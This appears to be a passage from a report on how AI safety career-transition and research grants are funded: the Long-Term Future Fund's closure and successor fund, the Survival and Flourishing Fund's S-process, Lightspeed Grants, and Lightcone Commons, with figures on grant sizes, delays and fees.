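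The fund published lists of invented but representative applications to show donors what different sums would fund. Even with $1 million over six months, it would give a physics PhD student $7,500 for four months to move into AI safety. A typical student or recent graduate from a top university who wanted time to take an introductory course, or to try a research project that did not excite the managers, would have been just above the funding bar before November 2022 but below it by the following summer. At $7.5 million, the fund might give a computer science PhD $85,000 for a new line of research after an earlier upskilling grant had produced little. The list included $12,000 toward a philosophy master's and $75,000 for a master's in conflict and security only at $10 million, more than the fund had ever spent in six months.

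The lists are a rough guide, because they leave out much of what the managers knew about real applicants. That same August, the fund gave an anonymous student $115,000 toward a master's in computer science at New York University. Still, upskilling was clearly among the first things the fund cut back on when money ran short. The managers might have lost little by turning down an average beginner, but they had few ways to tell early which beginners would do well.

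The appeal raised money fairly quickly. By September 13 the fund had raised about $1.1 million, which matching increased to $3.3 million, or about $550,000 a month. On December 21 EA Funds reported that donors had used the full $3.5 million match. The fund's bar for grants peaked around September, then fell back to roughly its early 2023 level. But the fund never reached its target in this period. From May 2023 to March 2024 it paid out an average of about $490,000 a month, less than half of what its managers thought they could spend well.

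It remained hard for beginners to get funding. In November 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund published another fictionalized list of grants at or just below its funding bar, ranging from $6,000 to $175,000. Nearly all the applicants on it had published research, advised governments or built up an organization, and none was a newcomer asking for money to study for a few months.

### Living from one grant to the next

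A person who leaves a job for a six-month grant has to start looking for the next source of income almost at once, as the fund acknowledged. Its stipends came without health insurance, an office or administrative help, and often offered less financial security than a job. Habryka thought self-employed people should be paid 20 to 40 percent more to make up for such costs, but the fund's 70 percent rule reduced their pay instead. Parikh defended the rule by arguing that grantees had more flexibility than most employees, and that the discount saved money and discouraged people who only wanted easy pay.

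During the 2023 shortage, a prospective donor suggested funding projects for three months at a time, so that the fund could start more of them while it waited for larger donations. A manager replied that living on a 12-month grant was already rough, and that with only three months guaranteed, some researchers would leave for universities or companies and others would spend much of the grant looking for work. The manager added that project leaders would struggle to hire, and that a student could hardly enroll for part of a semester.

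This is a good argument against three-month grants, but it also counts against much of what the fund did, because many of its stipends for study and independent research lasted six months or less. Logan Smith, who worked on tools for interpreting language models, lived on repeated six-month grants of $40,000. Smith and others produced results that Zhang counted among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023, though a senior researcher thought similar work at Anthropic was much more valuable. Renewal can work for someone whose research is going well, but it is less useful to a beginner who has no results to show after four months.

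The fund's managers sometimes steered people toward jobs. When Joseph Bloom received $50,000 to study how a type of AI model makes decisions, the manager in charge also encouraged him to apply to AI safety organizations, because people generally get more done there than alone. Such jobs were scarce, so the grant was a fallback. EA Funds also told donors that small grants might keep talented people in a community of grant seekers when they would be more useful in ordinary careers. It considered this a structural problem and did not expect to solve it.

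### Why the managers closed the fund

In August 2026 the managers decided to step back and close the fund instead of passing on its name. Parikh explained in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that donors had trusted particular people's judgment, and that a new team should earn its own reputation. Since 2017 the fund had made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million.

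Other funders had by then set up large programs for AI safety, including career transition grants, so the fund was less needed. The managers also had other work they found more valuable. Habryka, for instance, had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform where several donors fund projects together. Parikh still believed in having part-time managers with other jobs, but admitted that a steady stream of small grants was easier to handle with dedicated staff.

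Legal constraints were another reason for leaving. Many of the grants that most excited Parikh went to individuals, for-profit companies or projects close to policy. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which EA Funds was now part of. Over time, Parikh had started to consider only grants the Centre could easily handle. In 2023, the fund's lawyers had already asked it to publish explanations of its stipends, its eligibility rules and the charitable purpose of paying people to study. Parikh called the Centre's caution reasonable and described leaving as a matter of preference.

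About $3.7 million remained. The managers kept control of about $2.8 million, three-quarters of it, to fund existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The remaining $0.9 million, approximately, went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Because Habryka both managed the old fund and founded Lightcone Commons, the platform waived its fees on the old fund's money. One commenter pointed out that the larger conflict of interest was in choosing who would get the grants, since in such a small field many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

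### The Transformative AI Fund

The new fund has full-time staff, led by Lowe Lundin, who previously ran AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. It accepts applications at any time, including from individuals, and its grants are typically below $150,000. The Centre and EA Funds are also working on easier ways to handle legally complicated grants.

Lundin's team is more interested in new organizations than in individual careers. EA Funds expects far more money to reach the field soon, citing an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to planned philanthropic spending. Organizations can absorb money on that scale because they hire people and run projects. EA Funds argues that the field already has many ways to find and train people, such as fellowships, courses and upskilling grants, but far fewer ways to get an organization started. Good founders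 are rare, but more people might try if they could get early money without months of uncertainty. Whether a pilot project happens can depend on a first grant of $25,000, and many large funders do not make grants that small.

The argument is plausible, and BlueDot's transition grants have made it easier for some career changers to find support elsewhere. But the argument depends on a forecast about future donations, and EA Funds gave no count of founders who had failed to find money or of trained people who could not find jobs. New organizations also need staff who know the field, and some of them will have learned it on an upskilling grant. The physicist who wants six months to study can still apply to the Transformative AI Fund, but someone with a plan for a new research group fits its priorities better.

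EA Funds has not yet promised applicants a reply time. It said it would report on reply times and other measures every quarter, with the first report due before the end of 2026. That report does not appear to have been out as of early December.

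## The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants

When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, it sent much of its remaining money to Lightcone Commons, which divides money using a method from an older funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, provides most of the money for that older fund's grants. He was also the main donor to Lightspeed Grants, which took applications from individuals in 2023. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published list of grants, its rounds grew from $880,000 in the third quarter of 2019 to about $63 million in 2026. Very little of this went directly to people who wanted to study for a new career.

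### How the S-process divides the money

The fund calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". In each round, a small group of evaluators reads the applications and estimates how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant. For example, the first $20,000 might pay a research group's only salary, while the next $20,000 might buy better computers and do less good. A program then has the evaluators take turns giving money to the applicant each currently values most. The evaluators discuss the results and revise their estimates. Funders make similar estimates about the evaluators, which determine how much money each evaluator controls. Funders can also adjust the final amounts.

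In an invented example, two evaluators, Ana and Ben, control $50,000 each and take turns giving out $10,000 at a time, starting with Ana. For simplicity, each applicant's value per dollar stays the same until the applicant has the full amount requested.

| Applicant | Request | Ana's value per dollar | Ben's value per dollar | Result of taking turns | Result of averaging the values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
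| Physicist who wants to study | $30,000 | 9 | 0 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Training course | $40,000 | 6 | 8 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Research group | $60,000 | 4 | 6 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

Ana spends three turns on the physicist while Ben spends three on the course. Ana's fourth turn completes the course's budget, and the last $30,000 goes to the research group. Ben thinks the physicist's plan is worthless, but he can't veto it. If the fund averaged the two evaluators' values and funded the highest average first, the physicist would come last and get nothing. A funder who trusted Ana less could give her only $10,000 to allocate and Ben $90,000, and the physicist would then get $10,000.

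The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) intends this result. Much as the Long-Term Future Fund did, it favors projects that excite at least one evaluator over projects that everyone mildly likes. In 2025, the whole $200,000 recommendation for AI Safety Camp, a program in which newcomers work on research projects in teams, came from a group of three of the twelve evaluators. This approach helps unusual applicants, but money can also go to whoever has the most optimistic evaluator, who may be wrong.

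### Individuals and speculation grants

The fund can support individuals, but in its S-process rounds the money for them has gone through charities or universities. In 2025 it recommended $258,000 for research led by John Wentworth and $230,000 for research led by David Lorell, both through Lightcone Infrastructure, the charity that runs LessWrong. In 2026 it recommended $26,000 for Petr Salaba's research through Epistea, a Czech organization. The listed grant closest to a transition grant is $30,000 to Johns Hopkins University in 2020 for Milan Griffes to take a master's degree in mental health.

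The exceptions come from the fund's Initiative Committee, which makes grants without requiring applications, according to *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. In 2024 the committee recommended two direct payments: a $200,000 unconditional gift to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who has also served as an evaluator for the fund, and a $16,000 scholarship top-up for Haydn Belfield. A career changer cannot count on a grant from the committee, so our physicist would normally need a charity willing to act as fiscal sponsor.

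The physicist would probably also need a speculation grant, which is an advance from someone the fund has given a budget for making them. Applicants keep the advance even if the evaluators recommend less in the full round, and get the difference if they recommend more. Lorell had already been awarded $130,000 of the $230,000 this way. James Payor, another researcher, had an advance of $210,000 and kept all of it when the evaluators settled on $202,000.

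Speculation grants also act as a filter. Anyone who fills in the fund's application form automatically requests one, and only applicants who receive one are guaranteed consideration in the round. Evaluators can choose to consider others, but according to the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, more than 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant. A newcomer therefore has to persuade one of these grantors to fund them before the main evaluators are likely to see the application.

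### Money for training programs and the Long-Term Future Fund

More of the fund's money reaches newcomers through other organizations. The table shows the fund's total recommendations from 2019 to 2026 for the Long-Term Future Fund and four programs that train or house people entering the field. A matching pledge is money that the recipient gets only after raising funds elsewhere.

| Recipient | Years | Recommended outright | Matching pledges |
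|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2021, 2023 | $2.78 million | none |
| MATS, a mentorship program | 2023–2025 | $1.37 million | none |
| CEEALAR, a residence for people studying or doing research | 2021, 2022, 2026 | $0.95 million | $0.24 million |
| AI Safety Camp | 2021, 2025, 2026 | $0.45 million | $0.14 million |
| PIBBSS, which runs research fellowships | 2023, 2025, 2026 | $0.29 million | $1.48 million |

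The total is about $5.8 million outright and $1.9 million in pledges. The $2.78 million for the Long-Term Future Fund would have paid for about 75 of its average grants, though not all of its grants went to people changing careers. The training programs also spend part of their money on staff and rent. But the table leaves out several programs, such as the Tarbell fellowship for journalists, and understates what MATS received. In 2023 MATS kept an $885,000 speculation grant, although the evaluators had recommended far less.

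These are still small sums for a fund of this size. Tallinn has helped many people enter AI safety, but mostly by paying for programs that choose whom to support.

### Lightspeed Grants

Lightcone Infrastructure launched Lightspeed Grants in June 2023, seven months after FTX collapsed. Oliver Habryka, who ran it, thought existing funders asked for too much paperwork and took too long to answer. Lightspeed's form was supposed to take an hour or two. Requests could range from $5,000 to $5 million. Individuals could apply without a sponsor because the sponsorship service Hack Club Bank would act as one if needed. The program told applicants who planned to live on the money to include self-employment taxes in their budgets.

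Lightspeed promised most applicants an answer within 60 days. Applicants with an urgent reason could ask the people who made the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grants to decide within 14 days, and more than 200 did. The main round used the S-process with its own group of about five evaluators.

Lightspeed received about 600 requests totaling some $150 million, against an initial budget of $5 million. Habryka found $15 million to $20 million of grants that would have met the bar of earlier Survival and Flourishing Fund and Long-Term Future Fund rounds, and guessed that more time would have turned up another $5 million to $10 million. Lightspeed eventually recommended $9.62 million in grants, so at least a third of the amount Habryka thought worth funding by the earlier standard went unfunded.

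The Survival and Flourishing Fund listed 95 Lightspeed awards alongside its own for the second half of 2023. The Lightspeed awards funded about 16 percent of the requests but provided only 6 percent of the money requested. The median award was about $55,000, and the largest, for the research group Orthogonal, was $493,000.

Only one award, $10,600 for "Hu Alignment Upskilling", was explicitly for upskilling. It would last about two months at the $5,000 a month in Open Philanthropy's self-study example. A "Csendes Cavendish Scholarship" received $5,000, and "Krachun AI Safety Research" received $9,900. Larger awards to individuals were mostly for research, such as $88,900 for "Nabeshima Interpretability Study". The published list does not give project lengths, so the smallest awards may have supplemented other income. Lightspeed was open to beginners, but it mainly funded people who already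 had a project.

Habryka said that most rejections went out on schedule, but the awards due on August 6 were late. Funders needed about three weeks, instead of the one he had planned, to decide how much to give and which evaluators to follow. Tallinn was busy, and the number of applications had led to administrative mistakes. One person who had asked for a fast decision heard back within a week but was still waiting for the check two months later. Habryka offered advances to people in that position.

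Lightspeed split the awards into two tranches. Hu's award was $9,600 in the first and $1,000 in the second, while all $191,000 for "Carey AI Safety Research" was in the second. The first tranche adds up to about $5.7 million, close to the original budget, so Lightspeed probably funded the second with money it secured later. Lightcone does not appear to have published what each person finally received, or to have held another grant round.

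The recipient whose grant was delayed thought that a process built for organizations was a poor way to support individuals. This person thought funders should either pay for specific projects without expecting to provide someone's whole income, or act more like employers, with regular feedback and rolling payments. The delay supports the point, because an organization can often cover a late payment from its reserves, while someone who has left a job to study may have to go back to work.

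### Dustin Moskovitz joins the 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund kept growing without Lightspeed. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve evaluators recommended $34.33 million that year, against an estimate of $10 million to $20 million. Much of the difference came from three evaluators in a group called the Freedom Track, who recommended $14 million when the fund had expected $2 million to $4 million.

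The Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated $20 million to $40 million in grants for 2026 and named Tallinn as the funder. Its list of grants for that round also names Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, as a funder. The entries add up to about $29 million from Moskovitz and $25 million from Tallinn, who also made $9 million in matching pledges.

Moskovitz took over much of the cost of some earlier grants. For example, Tallinn was listed as the only funder of Payor's $202,000 in 2025, but in 2026 Moskovitz's share was $198,000 and Tallinn's was $9,000. Overall, Moskovitz's money seems to have added to Tallinn's rather than replaced it, since Tallinn's total was almost the same in both years.

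The evaluators had trouble keeping up with applications. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a round with more than 200 applications left after the speculation-grant filter. The fund expected each evaluator to spend about 30 hours on the round, or at most nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz spent longer but still felt short of time, and thought the process "was clearly breaking down". He was still positive about the fund and wanted more money for the projects he had chosen.

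### Lightcone Commons

Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in the summer of 2026, partly to fix these problems. It uses the S-process, but evaluators can skip applications outside their field, and applicants do not need a speculation grant. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected the first round to give out $15 million to $25 million, with further rounds every three months.

Tallinn offered $10 million if other funders put in as much, and Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million. Two anonymous donors, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund were to provide most of the rest. Funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. If only Tallinn and Moskovitz wanted to fund the physicist's $30,000 request, Tallinn would pay $20,000 and Moskovitz $10,000. No funder or evaluator can block another's grant.

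Individuals can apply. Lightcone Commons' *Apply* says that the platform will decide whether their work counts as charitable and, if so, provide a fiscal sponsor. If it does not, they can still get money from funders who are not limited to charitable grants. The form has four required sections, and applicants can edit it after submitting. People in India and Russia probably won't be able to receive grants, although Habryka agreed to look into paying Indian researchers under service contracts.

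The first round closed on August 23, with recommendations due around October 23. One commenter calculated that applicants might wait two to five months for an answer. Habryka replied that later waits should average about two months and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds in 2027. For urgent cases, a funder can give someone a budget for immediate grants, and the next round pays back each grant if it supports the same project. Habryka wants most successful applicants to eventually get some money this way within one or two weeks, but he expected few such grants in the first round. By November 2026, Lightcone Commons had decided the first round's grants and published a report on them.

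Funders normally pay 5 percent on top of their grants, with 3 percent going to the platform and 2 percent to the evaluators. A $30,000 study grant would earn its evaluators $600 between them, while a $1 million grant to an organization would earn them $20,000. The fee depends on how much money funders entrust to evaluators, so favoring large grants does not raise their pay, but it does let them recommend the same sum with much less reading. Staff screen and rate every application first, which should help small ones get noticed but also gives the staff's opinions some influence.

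### Whether these funders are independent of Open Philanthropy

Before 2026, Tallinn's money was a real alternative to Open Philanthropy, at least for people who could get it through a program or a sponsor. The two are now less financially separate. Moskovitz supplied almost half of the money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 recommendations and planned to supply about a fifth of the first Lightcone Commons round. His largest grant in the 2026 list, about $3 million, was for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs Lightcone Commons.

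The decisions are still fairly independent. Moskovitz can choose which evaluators to follow, but they do not work for Open Philanthropy, and he cannot stop Tallinn or anyone else from funding a project. The evaluators Habryka named for the first round included Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose views on AI risk differ considerably from those of many Open Philanthropy staff. A physicist Open Philanthropy had turned down would get a new assessment from them. Someone the Long-Term Future Fund had turned down might not, since its former managers Habryka and Parikh were also evaluators.

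The larger risk is that several funders could lose money at the same time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily invested in AI. If so, a crash in AI companies could shrink Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons together, much as longtermist funding shrank in 2022. In that case, having separate evaluators would not help an applicant much.
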